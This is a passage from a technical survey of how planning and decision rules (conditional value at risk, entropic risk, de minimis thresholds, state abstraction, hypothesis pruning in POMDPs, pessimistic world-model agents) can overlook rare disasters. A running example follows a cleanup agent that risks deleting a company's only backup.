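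The planner could instead assign the cell its own worst-case average of −10,000, but this gives the wrong result when the cell is only part of an option. If an option leads to this cell half the time and to 0 otherwise, the disaster has a probability of 0.0005. It therefore fills only half of the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which average −5,000. The planner would calculate −10,000 if it assigned the cell −10,000, or −0.01 if it assigned the cell −0.01. To get −5,000, it has to keep the cell's two outcomes separate.

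Conditional value at risk penalizes spread, and so does REU with a cautious risk function like p². Merging outcomes at their accurate mean removes spread, so if it changes an option's score under either rule, it always makes the option look safer than it is.

### Cautious rules that survive regrouping

One family of cautious rules does survive merging. *Entropic risk* valuation, also called exponential valuation, converts each utility into an exponential before averaging and converts the result back:

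V = −(1/b) × ln Σ P(o) × e^(−b × U(o)).

The positive number b sets how cautious the planner is. V is the option's *certainty equivalent*, the sure utility that the planner would value as highly as the gamble. If each cell is assigned its own certainty equivalent, V_C, calculated from the probabilities within the cell, then P(C) × e^(−b × V_C) equals the sum of P(o) × e^(−b × U(o)) over the cell's members. The cell therefore contributes the same amount as its members would separately, as in the derivation for expected utility.

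With b = 0.001, the cell containing +10 and −10,000 has a certainty equivalent of about −3,136. An option that leads to this cell half the time and to 0 otherwise is worth about −2,486, whether the planner lists the disaster separately or assigns the whole cell a value of −3,136. If the planner instead assigns the cell its mean of −0.01, the option's value comes out at about −0.005, so the protection depends on summarizing the cell by its certainty equivalent.

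This property is useful to a planner that looks many steps ahead, because the planner has to reduce each branch of the future to a single number before comparing branches. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) bases a theory of planning with limited computing power on a valuation of this form, called free energy. Ordinary averaging and worst-case planning are limiting cases of free energy.

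The exponential also makes the rule very sensitive to improbable disasters. With b still at 0.001, if an option is worth +10 except for a one-in-a-million chance of −50,000, that chance lowers its expected utility by only 0.05 but brings its certainty equivalent down to about −36,000. A smaller b would reduce this sensitivity, but no single setting suits both small losses and enormous ones. The certainty equivalent may also be harder to estimate than the mean, because it depends heavily on the rarest outcomes in the cell.

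*Maximin*, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is also unaffected by grouping if each cell has the value of its worst member. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024) applies it to people who choose between verbal descriptions, such as contract clauses. Someone negotiating a contract may treat the other side as an adversary and ask how each clause could be used against her. She ranks descriptions by their worst possible instances.

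Piermont and Pivato prove that a complete and transitive ranking of descriptions has this form exactly when it meets two conditions. First, a more specific description must be at least as good as a vaguer one that covers it. Second, if two descriptions are each strictly better than a third, then "one or the other" must be too. The first condition applies even when the added detail is bad. A maximin agent already values "disk space freed" at its worst instance, so changing the description to "disk space freed and backup destroyed" does not lower its value.

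An agent that uses maximin, judging each description by its worst instance, would not assume that "disk space freed" is a good outcome. But nearly every description has a terrible instance. Careful deletion could also destroy the backup if the agent confirms the wrong file as junk, so maximin ranks the two commands as equal even if one is a thousand times more likely to destroy it. The rule also requires someone to know the worst instance, and an agent that has never thought of a backup will use a milder one.

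### Ignoring small probabilities

Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.001. A cleanup could destroy a company's data in twenty separate ways, each with a probability of 0.0005, and no two can happen together. If the agent lists them separately, all twenty fall below the threshold and the cleanup looks safe. If it groups them into one outcome, "data lost", the probability is 0.01 and the agent has to consider it. With a utility of −50,000 for lost data and +10 otherwise, the agent values the cleanup at +10 when the outcomes are listed separately and −490.1 when they are grouped.

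In this case the coarser list is safer because the more detailed one hides the danger, though more detail would help a planner that uses conditional value at risk.

Risk managers call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports that the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, while the philosopher Bradley Monton sets it near 1 in 2 quadrillion.

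Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, explains why anyone would want such a rule. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if there is a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, and the war would kill several billion people, refusing causes several deaths in expectation. Expected utility theory then seems to require you to hand over the wallet. A probability threshold lets you delete the war from the list of outcomes, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and keep your wallet.

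Smith accepts that this simple version depends on the grouping. Using the most detailed list available, which comes closest to the grand world, can fail because a sufficiently detailed list gives every outcome a probability below the threshold. The planner then ignores every outcome, and the calculation has no answer. In an example from Pruss (2022), a lottery pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large N. The lottery is obviously worth playing, yet each result is too improbable to count. Limiting the total probability that a planner may ignore would prevent this, but as Pruss points out, it doesn't determine which results to ignore.

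The theory of belief in *Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2021) suggests one way to choose. Given a particular question, a person keeps the most probable answers, along with any that tie with them, until their total probability reaches a threshold, and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.999, an agent asking how the cleanup will end has to keep all twenty ways of losing data, because the harmless result accounts for only 0.99 and the twenty are equally probable. But whether the agent keeps a loss still depends on how the question divides the outcomes. If there is only one way to lose the data, with probability 0.0008, the agent drops it. If the agent then divides the harmless result into 10,000 equally likely versions, the loss becomes the most probable single answer and the agent keeps it.

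Kosonen examines several more careful rules. Grouping outcomes by utility would combine the twenty losses, since they are equally bad. But *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* objects that this can still divide outcomes too finely, because every additional second could add a little utility to the world. *Tail discounting* avoids the problem by ordering outcomes from worst to best and discarding a fixed amount of probability from each end. In the cleanup example, discarding 0.001 from each end leaves 0.009 of the 0.01 chance of losing data, so the cleanup is worth about −441 however finely the agent divides the loss.

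This is an improvement, but tail discounting is not partition invariant either. If there is only one way to lose the data, with a probability of 0.0005, the rule discards it and values the cleanup at +10. If the agent has already merged all the outcomes into one at their mean value, that single outcome is certain and worth about −15, so the rule discards nothing. Kosonen also shows that tail discounting violates *independence*, the principle that if one option is better than another, a chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second when everything else is equal. An agent that violates it in this way can be led through a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Kosonen concludes that such problems undermine discounting as a theory of rational choice.

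### The case against de minimis thresholds, and the best defense

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a theory of how people should choose shouldn't include a probability threshold below which risks may be ignored. They imagine a risk that is negligible for each small community but almost certain to kill someone in the population as a whole. If the communities decide separately, a threshold lets each one ignore the risk, so together they ignore a nearly certain death. The same could happen with a company's software agents. If they make five million deletions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one disaster is over 99%.

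Applying the threshold to the whole population over time instead would require a regulator assessing a new chemical to predict its long-run effects along with those of chemicals not yet introduced. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the de minimis principle gives the wrong answer when applied locally and is too demanding to save anyone effort when applied globally. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Aven and Seif have defended the principle as a useful perspective for handling risk in practice. It may well be useful for many everyday decisions, but that doesn't show when a local judgment is safe.

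Their other objection concerns two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in a child with a rare condition. A planner that ignores this chance has to rank the paints equally, although the riskier one is never better and sometimes worse. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that one option should rank above another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.

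The strongest defense is Smith's proposal to measure smallness by abnormality instead of probability. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive to the shops would need one, such as failed brakes, but the drawing of a particular lottery ticket would not, however many tickets there are. In his theory, abnormality determines which outcomes a person may ignore, and probability still determines the weights of the others.

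This answers the grouping objection. "A or B" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, because explaining either one is enough to explain it. So if a cell is too normal to ignore, at least one of its parts is too, and splitting the cell can't let a planner ignore all of it. Splitting can still let the planner ignore some of the parts, which can change the rule's advice, but Smith proves that the advice stops changing once the list is detailed enough.

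In a later paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith answers the dominance objection by using ordinary expected utility to break ties, which selects the safer paint. Kosonen shows that a tiebreaker is not always enough. Suppose the threshold is 3%, option A pays $10 with probability 0.5 and $100 with probability 0.01, and option B is the same except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one state. The chance of $100 is below the threshold for both options. After the planner deletes that outcome, A is worth about $5.05 and B is worth $5, so there is no tie to break and the planner chooses A, the worse option. Smith's version avoids this problem because it ignores the same states for every option.

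Smith also answers the objection that abnormality lets people ignore severe dangers, such as high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Abnormality depends on the evidence. A high level in one sample would not need explaining just because average levels are low, but it would if the sample had passed a thorough test. By the same reasoning, an agent may ignore the chance that a directory contains a backup if somebody has searched it and found none, but not if the agent knows only that most directories contain none. A probability threshold alone cannot make this sensible distinction.

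Smith leaves one difficulty open. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested them all, so the failure of any one would be abnormal. The collapse of the roof is then equally abnormal, and a person may ignore it, even though twenty small probabilities can add up to a large one. The twenty ways to lose data have the same structure. If each would need a special explanation, then under the theory the agent may ignore "data lost" as well as every item on the detailed list. Both lists then give the cleanup a value of +10, although its expected utility is −490.1.

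### When there are no probabilities at all

A planner that doesn't know how likely the states are might give them equal probabilities and then maximize expected utility. Gustafsson (2022) calls this the Laplace rule in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. Suppose option A is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and option B is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, A has an expected utility of 5 and B has 4, so the planner chooses A. If the planner splits the second state into two states with the same consequences, each of the three states gets a probability of 1/3. A then has an expected utility of 4 and B has 5, so the planner chooses B.

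For the two delete commands, the rule is very cautious when there are only two states. It gives the backup a probability of one half, which rules out the broad command. But the agent can divide the harmless state into many states by listing different combinations of old logs. Once it has listed 25,005 harmless states, the probability of the backup is low enough that the rule favors the broad command, even though the agent has learned nothing new about backups.

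Binmore considers this sensitivity fatal to the Laplace rule. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities shares it, and proves this with a short series of choices. Suppose o₁ is worth 2 and 1 in two states, and o₂ is worth 1 and 2. If nothing makes either state more likely, the options are equally good. Splitting the second state in two makes o₁ worth (2, 1, 1) and o₂ worth (1, 2, 2). If splitting makes no difference, they are still equally good. A third option, o₃, is worth (2, 2, 1). It differs from o₂ only by a swap of the first and third states, so those two are equally good as well. Then o₁ and o₃ must also be equally good, but o₃ is better in the second state and the same in the others. The proof also assumes that two options equally as good as a third are equally as good as each other, and that adding an option does not change how the others compare.

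Any rule must therefore violate one of these principles. Maximin is unaffected by splitting, but it violates dominance by ranking o₁ and o₃ as equal, since both have a worst outcome of 1. Leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, satisfies dominance but is sensitive to splitting.

Gustafsson suggests a principled way of dividing states, in which two states are separated only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. As he notes, this would probably produce an enormous number of states, since almost any difference between states would change the outcome of some option. It would also be of little use to the agent with the backup, because the number of ways a directory can be harmless is unrelated to how often companies keep their only backup there.

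## Planners that merge states or prune unlikely hypotheses

Planning programs often make a large problem manageable by merging states that seem alike or deleting hypotheses that seem unlikely. A planner that merges two states loses the detail that distinguished them and has to act the same way in both. A planner that prunes hypotheses becomes too confident in the ones it keeps, and this overconfidence matters more when the possible losses are large. More cautious planners keep a set of plausible accounts of the world and judge each option by the worst result that any of them predicts. This protects them only if at least one account predicts a result at least as bad as the one that would actually occur.

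### Merging states removes choices

Researchers usually study merging states in a *Markov decision process*, a model of decisions made in steps. It has states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a *reward*, a number for how good each step is. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a *state abstraction* as a function φ that assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). Detailed states with the same φ(s) form one cell.

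To plan with abstract states, the planner needs to know what each action does in them. It gives every detailed state a weight w(s), with the weights in each cell adding up to 1, and averages the rewards:

R_φ(C, a) = Σ w(s) × R(s, a), summing over the states s in the cell C.

The planner averages the probabilities of moving to other cells in the same way. It then solves this smaller problem, which gives it one action per cell. When it acts, it finds the cell containing the current state and takes that cell's action.

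Suppose the agent with the full disk can look inside the directory before choosing a command and always tell whether the backup is there. It should then use the broad delete command when the backup is elsewhere and delete carefully when the backup is inside. This policy is worth 0.999×10 + 0.001×8 = 9.998 on average. If the agent merges the two states into "directory contains files", it has to use the same command in both. With the states weighted 0.999 and 0.001, it faces the original choice again and always deletes carefully.

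The correct weights prevent a disaster, but the agent still loses about 2 units per cleanup because of the merging. Abel calls this shortfall the *value loss* of an abstraction, and observes that an agent cannot learn a good policy that its abstract states cannot represent. Partition invariance does not prevent this loss, because it applies to a fixed list of options, and merging the two states removes the option of looking first and then choosing.

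The weights also cause trouble, because the abstraction does not determine them. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many abstract models are possible for the same merge. An agent that bases its weights on its own past cleanups may give the backup state a weight of zero, which makes the broad command look better.

Sometimes no choice of weights is right, because what happens after a merged state depends on how the agent reached it, and the abstract model keeps no record of that. In an example from *Predictive Representations*, an abstraction merges states 2a and 2b, although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b leads to state 4. Similarly, an agent might reach a directory of old logs through a temporary folder and a directory with the backup through an archive folder. If its model records only that a directory is open, it has to use the same chance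 of disaster in both cases, although an agent that remembered opening the archive folder would be more careful.

A planner can merge two states without making its decisions worse if every action has the same long-run value in both. For example, the distance from the left wall makes no difference to someone walking down an empty hallway. Such merges can greatly shrink a problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) reports an example with 1.7 million states but only 178 distinct values.

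Abel also gives limits on the loss from merges that are only approximately right. If the value of each action differs by at most ε between merged states, the loss is at most 2ε × R_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the planner multiplies rewards for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, the limit is 20,000ε, so if ε is 0.0001, the planner could lose up to 2 units out of a possible total of 100.

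A planner that applied this test would never merge the two directories, because the value of the broad command differs between them by 50,010. But the test requires the value of each action in the full problem, and the purpose of merging states is to avoid calculating those values. Savage's condition for a safe small world has the same drawback.

### Deleting only what is irrelevant

A planner can also merge states by deleting a variable, which makes states that differed only in that variable identical. Boutilier and colleagues describe a method that ranks variables by their influence on the reward, keeps the most important ones and anything that affects them, and deletes the rest. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a lab. If coffee matters far more than the other tasks, the robot can ignore the mail and the mess when it plans.

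This method limits the loss in advance, and a variable worth 50,000 units would rank high. But it picks the important variables before considering what the planner can control. Boutilier and colleagues point out that it may keep a variable that strongly affects reward but that the agent cannot influence, and drop a less important one that the agent can influence. The agent might therefore keep track of fires in the data center and ignore a colleague's unfinished work.

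*Task scoping* is stricter and deletes only what it can prove irrelevant. *Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method for problems in which every action has a known result. The algorithm starts with the facts mentioned in the goal, then finds the actions that change them and what those actions require. If a requirement already holds at the start and none of these actions can disturb it, the planner can take it for granted. Otherwise the algorithm adds the requirement to the list of relevant facts and repeats the process. When nothing is left to add, it deletes everything else.

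In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a robot in a playroom has to frighten a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell, which works only while music is playing. The robot needs the lights on to find the button that starts the music. If the music is already playing, the lights and the button are irrelevant. The thermostat is always irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues prove that every plan for the reduced problem also works in the original, and that the reduction preserves an optimal plan. In a task based on the video game Minecraft, scoping reduced the number of states from about 10¹³⁵ to about 10²⁵ and the total time from 168 seconds to about 5.

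The proof assumes that the goal includes everything that matters. The playroom robot may knock the thermostat when it moves its hand, but the algorithm treats the movement as the same action whether or not this happens. It records the temperature as a side effect but leaves side effects out of the problem it gives to the planner.

If an agent's goal is "disk space freed", the backup is irrelevant to the goal. Both delete commands achieve the goal, and the broad one is faster, so it is the optimal plan, even if the original model includes the fact that the only backup is in the directory. The algorithm has made no error, because the goal as written doesn't depend on the backup. If the goal also requires the backup to survive, the algorithm has to keep the backup's status, since the broad command can change it.

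One way to write such requirements is to count dangers. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives the planning problem a variable that counts the dangers a plan has triggered. A plan is safe only if it reaches the goal and the final count is within a set limit. Scoping would then have to keep any fact that could affect the count, but someone still has to decide which events are dangers.

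Merging can account for danger in a similar way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows two states to merge only if they have the same safety label, the same available actions and the same possible probabilities of moving to each cell. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) uses a worst-case calculation instead. It defines a state's value as the chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe region, and it gives a group of possible next states a value of 0 if any of them is unsafe.

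Either rule would keep the label "disk space freed" from hiding a lost backup, as long as the detailed model labels that outcome unsafe. But the worst-case rule can make a crude model useless. In one example from *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, the merged model is consistent with both certainly reaching the goal and never reaching it.

### Dropping a merge during the search

Some planners temporarily merge actions while they search. They usually use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures from random simulations and runs more simulations of promising actions. If several actions seem equivalent, the planner can pool their results to learn about all of them faster.

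In *Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods*, Schmöcker, Kampmann and Dockhorn (2025) merge two actions if their immediate rewards differ by at most ε_a and their probabilities of leading to each group of next states differ by at most ε_t in total.

Suppose losing the backup harms the company only later, when it needs the files. The immediate rewards of the two delete commands are then 10 and 8. The broad command leads to "backup lost" with probability 0.001 and to "backup intact" with probability 0.999, while careful deletion always leads to "backup intact". The differences in probability for the two outcomes add up to 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. The smallest nonzero ε_t in the experiments was 0.4, so with that setting and an ε_a of 2, the planner would merge the commands. The tolerance ε_t limits how much the probabilities can differ, regardless of how bad each outcome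 is.

An older method called pruned OGA combines merging with pruning. When it compares two actions, it ignores any next state whose probability is below a threshold. With a threshold above 0.001, it therefore ignores the loss of the backup when deciding whether to merge the commands. *Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms* (2025) points out that merged actions available in the same state get identical scores, and that pruned OGA chooses between them at random during the search.

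Schmöcker and colleagues explain why a planner should eventually undo such merges. Suppose there are four actions, of which the fourth is best and the third is second best. Merging the first with the second and the third with the fourth helps the planner quickly identify the second pair as better. But while the third and fourth actions stay merged, the planner cannot determine that the fourth is better, however long it searches.

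An earlier proposal was to drop all merges at a fixed point in the search. When Schmöcker and colleagues tested this on 13 planning problems with noisy results, it usually did worse than keeping a good abstraction throughout. Their own method drops the merge for one action at a time, once there is enough evidence that the action's own record is a better guide than the pooled one. When they used very coarse merges and reduced the noise, their method improved the average score on all 13 problems. In one problem based on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die on a grid, the score rose from about 403 to about 540.

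This is an improvement for ordinary mistakes, which show up in many simulations, but it helps less with rare disasters. If no simulation of the broad command happens to include the backup, that command's own results are all +10. The planner can then be confident enough to separate the commands, and it will rank the broad one first.

### Removing improbable states

CIRCA, a system for controlling aircraft and other machines, shows why engineers prune. Its planner, described in *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 2013, originally from 1996), works outward from the starting state. Whenever an event could lead to failure, the planner adds an action that will prevent the failure in time. A scheduler then checks whether the onboard computer can carry out all these actions by their deadlines.

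If the schedule is too full, the planner removes the least probable states and tries again, raising its cutoff until everything fits. The paper's example is "aircraft flies into a tornado". The aircraft might lose any part of its structure and end up at any angle or altitude, so even listing the consequences would be difficult. Removing the tornado is reasonable here because CIRCA must guarantee a response to every failure it considers. If it kept the tornado, it might produce no plan at all, and the aircraft would be unprotected against more likely dangers as well.

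Atkins and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff has weaknesses. They removed states "based solely on probability", and hoped that a later version would also consider how close a state was to failure. Several removed states might also lead to the same later state, whose total probability could then exceed the cutoff. CIRCA also does not update a state's probability if the planner finds a new route to that state after examining it. Atkins and colleagues note that this error can only make probabilities too low. Overestimates would be safer, because an underestimate can lead the planner to delete a state that is likely enough to keep.

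CIRCA also watches for the states it has removed and makes a new plan if one occurs. This helps when there is still time to act, as there may be after a landing gear fault. It would not help the agent with the broad delete command, because that agent would detect the removed state only after destroying the backup.

### What pruning does to a belief

The standard model of planning from a belief is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Each hypothesis in the belief has a probability, often called its weight. A planner commonly prunes by keeping either the K most likely hypotheses or all those with weights above a threshold. It then *renormalizes*, dividing the remaining weights by their sum so that they add to 1 again.

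Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about the directory, as in the earlier example: it holds only old logs (0.9), old logs and unfinished work (0.099), or the only backup (0.001). The agent drops the third hypothesis if it keeps only the two most likely or removes any with a probability below 0.01. After renormalizing, the other two have weights of about 0.901 and 0.099, and nothing in the belief shows that a hypothesis was removed.

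The deletion also limits what the agent can learn later. Suppose it notices a file name that is 1,000 times as likely to appear when the backup is there as when it isn't. The probability of the backup would rise from 0.001 to about one half under the full belief, but it stays at zero under the pruned one, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the strength of the evidence.

A planner that prunes unlikely hypotheses can discard a large share of the probability. Suppose a directory has ten files, and each has an independent 90% chance of being junk. The most likely single hypothesis is that all ten are junk, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A planner that keeps only this hypothesis and renormalizes will treat it as certain, ignoring the roughly 65% chance that at least one file is not junk.

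Lemberg and Indelman (2025), in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models*, identify the same problem in robots that have to classify the objects around them. They note that pruning makes it impossible to assess the risk if a deleted hypothesis turns out to be true. A robot may receive observations suggesting that it deleted the true hypothesis, but it cannot work out how likely that is, because it no longer calculates the probabilities of deleted hypotheses. To be sure of keeping the most likely hypotheses, it would first have to calculate the probability of every hypothesis.

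### How much pruning can cost

Barenboim, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2023), in *Data Association Aware POMDP Planning with Hypothesis Pruning Performance Guarantees*, put a limit on the error that pruning hypotheses can cause. They consider a robot that cannot always tell which landmark it is looking at. In their opening example, the robot sees part of a wall that could belong to a corridor leading to its goal or be next to a pit. It may head for the pit if it settles on the corridor too early. Keeping both hypotheses makes it gather more information first. But the number of hypotheses grows quickly, reaching 2¹⁰, or 1,024, after ten steps with two indistinguishable landmarks.

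Let R_max be the largest size a reward can have, positive or negative, and let T be the number of steps the planner looks ahead. If the planner deletes hypotheses with a total weight of at most Δ at each step, then for any fixed policy

|full value − pruned value| ≤ R_max × Δ × (T² + 3T) / 2.

The last factor comes from counting how many rewards each deletion can distort. Hypotheses deleted at the start can distort all T later rewards. Those deleted at step 1 can distort T rewards, those deleted at step 2 can distort T − 1, and so on, so deletions from step 1 onward contribute T(T + 1)/2. The total is (T² + 3T)/2, and each distortion is at most R_max × Δ.

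For ten steps, the factor is 65. If the planner deletes 1% of the weight at each step and R_max is 1, it can misjudge a policy by at most 0.65. If R_max is 10,000, the limit is 6,500. The planner could then keep the limit below 1 only by deleting no more than about 1.5 millionths of the weight per step, so it would have to keep a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis.

These figures apply when the policy is already chosen. A planner that uses pruned values to choose a policy may overestimate the value of its choice and underestimate that of the best alternative. Barenboim and colleagues therefore add any sampling error to the limit and double the total. Even without sampling error, 0.65 and 6,500 become 1.3 and 13,000.

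Unlike an ordinary threshold, the bound accounts for the size of the possible loss and limits the total weight deleted, so a planner cannot discard twenty separate ways of losing data just because each is improbable. Barenboim and colleagues turn it into a pruning method in which the user states an acceptable loss, and the planner calculates Δ and deletes hypotheses as long as their total weight does not exceed it.

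But the planner has to include the disaster in R_max. In the two-column version of the disk-space problem, T is 1 and Δ is 0.001, so the last factor is 2. With R_max at 50,000, the limit on the error is 100. The true error is about 50. Both are far larger than the broad command's apparent advantage of 2 units, so the agent should not prune. If somebody sets R_max to 10, the largest reward in the remaining hypothesis, the limit is 0.02 and the pruning looks harmless.

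The bound also allows for the worst loss under every hypothesis, so when R_max is large, the planner has to keep harmless hypotheses as well as dangerous ones and may run out of time.

### A test with waypoints

Barenboim and colleagues compared four methods in a simulation. A robot had 60 steps to visit three waypoints in order, with ambiguous landmarks near each one. Every method had a planning budget of 20 seconds. The table gives the share of 10 trials in which the robot reached each waypoint, with each pruning method at the best setting the researchers found.

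| Method | First waypoint | Second waypoint | Third waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune within an acceptable loss | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Keep only the likeliest hypothesis | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Delete hypotheses with probability below 0.1 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Keep every hypothesis | 100% | 30% | 20% |

The planner did worst when it kept every hypothesis, because it spent so much time on each possible future that it could explore only a few. This is good evidence that pruning can be worthwhile. The evidence that the new method beats simpler kinds of pruning is weaker, since the difference between nine successes out of ten and six out of ten could easily be chance.

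The reward in this experiment was based on the distance to the next waypoint, and there was no pit. A robot that followed the wrong hypothesis lost time but could correct its course later. With a single hypothesis, the robot reached the last waypoint in six of ten trials, but that is little evidence of how safe the method would be where one mistake is irreversible.

### Keeping or recovering what was pruned

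It is sometimes possible to consider every hypothesis without listing them all. Lemberg and Indelman study a robot that has to identify several objects, each of which makes some area unsafe depending on what it is. With 10 objects and 1,000 possible types, there are 10³⁰ combinations. But if the types are independent once the objects' positions are known, the sum over all combinations splits into a separate sum for each object:

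Σ f₁(c₁) × f₂(c₂) × … × f_N(c_N) = (Σ f₁(c₁)) × (Σ f₂(c₂)) × … × (Σ f_N(c_N)).

The left side adds up 10³⁰ products, while the right side needs only 10 sums of 1,000 terms each. Both give the same probability of staying safe.

The same method would work for a directory of 100 files if each had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of being the only copy of something. There are more than 10³⁰ combinations of replaceable and irreplaceable files, but the agent can account for all of them, including the rare ones, by calculating the chance that no file is irreplaceable as 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.999. If the files were all more likely to be irreplaceable on an archive server, the agent could do the calculation once for each kind of server and average the results.

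In simulations, Lemberg and Indelman's estimates were about as accurate as those from an exhaustive calculation. The shortcut requires a safety condition that breaks down object by object, and the robot must be evaluating a fixed sequence of actions or a policy it already has. Lemberg and Indelman leave for future work the search for the best policy that responds to new observations.

Making a planner more risk-averse does not make up for deleting hypotheses. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives bounds for planners that use a simplified model with conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. The bounds depend on how much the simplification changes the probability that the total cost stays below any given level. Deleting the backup hypothesis changes that probability by at most about 0.001, but if the planner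 averages the worst 0.1% of outcomes, that hypothesis may account for all of them.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies the same measure to the cost of each step under the current belief. Its bounds on the error from approximating the belief include a factor of 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst outcomes that the planner averages. For the worst 0.1%, that factor is 1,000, so a planner that concentrates on rarer disasters needs a more accurate belief.

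A planner can also try to replace hypotheses it has lost. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) describes a planner that checks how well its remaining hypotheses fit each new observation. If their total weight falls below a threshold, such as 0.3, the planner asks a language model for new hypotheses and gives them the rest of the weight. For example, if the old hypotheses have a total weight of 0.2, the new ones share 0.8.

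This could help a robot recover after it looks in a cupboard and finds none of the things it expected. But it works only if an observation conflicts with the belief. If a backup has an ordinary file name and looks like an old log, the agent's remaining hypotheses fit what it observes, and it has no reason to look for others until the files are gone.

### Judging options by the worst plausible world model

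A planner can judge each option by the hypothesis under which it does worst, instead of averaging over all the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a complete *world model*, which predicts what will follow from any action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a version in which the planner has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, instead of a single estimate. If these sets are independent of each other, the planner can efficiently find the policy with the best worst case by working backward one step at a time.

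Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of hitting the backup is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500. The expected utility of the broad command then ranges from about 9.5 down to −90. Careful deletion is worth 8, so an agent that chooses by worst-case expected utility deletes carefully. Unlike a planner that applies maximin to individual outcomes, this agent still accounts for how likely the disaster is, because it averages over outcomes within each world model.

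Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized learning agent that prunes unlikely world models. It keeps the models with the highest current probability, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen level, β. It then looks for the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of these models. It can also hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator, which lets it learn without trying risky actions itself.

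Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will, with high probability, avoid causing events of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers have not listed those events in advance. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, while handing control to the mentor less and less often.

The choice of β is a form of pruning. With the three hypotheses about the directory, a β of 0.99 is too low to keep the backup hypothesis, because the two most likely hypotheses already have a total weight of 0.999. The agent then runs the broad command if those two make it look worthwhile. With a β of 0.9995, the agent keeps the backup hypothesis, under which the broad command is worth −50,000, so it deletes carefully. That hypothesis determines the pessimistic agent's choice, even though an agent that averages would give it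 a weight of only 0.001.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a separate safety check on an AI system's actions. The check looks for a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and pessimistic about the proposed action. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of harm under this hypothesis is at least as high as the true chance. The system could then block any action for which this estimate is too high. The calculation requires probabilities over a vast range of hypotheses, and the paper leaves open how to turn its theorems into a practical safeguard.

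Both sets of results assume that the true world model is among those the agent started with. If it is not, even the worst model in the set may be far too optimistic. Suppose every model assigns a probability of 1 in 30,000 or less to hitting the backup. The broad command's estimated value is then about 8.3 even under the worst model, so the pessimistic agent prefers it to careful deletion, although the broad command's true value is −40.01. More experience may not correct the mistake, because a long run of harmless cleanups fits the optimistic models very well.

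The set can protect the agent in a particular decision without containing the exact truth. A model that puts the chance at 1 in 500 would make the agent delete carefully, even though the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Adding more pessimistic models could therefore help, but a large enough set will include some in which careful deletion also destroys the backup. No command would then look safe, and Cohen and Hutter's agent would have to rely on its mentor, who may not know about the backup either.

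## Planners that simulate only some futures

Many planners estimate the value of an action by simulating a random sample of futures and averaging the results. The sample may not include a rare disaster, even if the planner's model gives that disaster the correct probability. A planner can reduce this risk by simulating dangerous futures more often than they would occur and giving them proportionally less weight in the average. This works only if someone, or an earlier round of simulation, has identified roughly which futures are dangerous.

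### The chance of missing a rare event

In *Monte Carlo planning*, a program runs a model of the world many times, using random numbers to settle chance events, and averages the results of each action. One simulation leaves out an event of probability p with probability 1 − p. The chance that K independent simulations all leave it out is therefore

(1 − p)^K.

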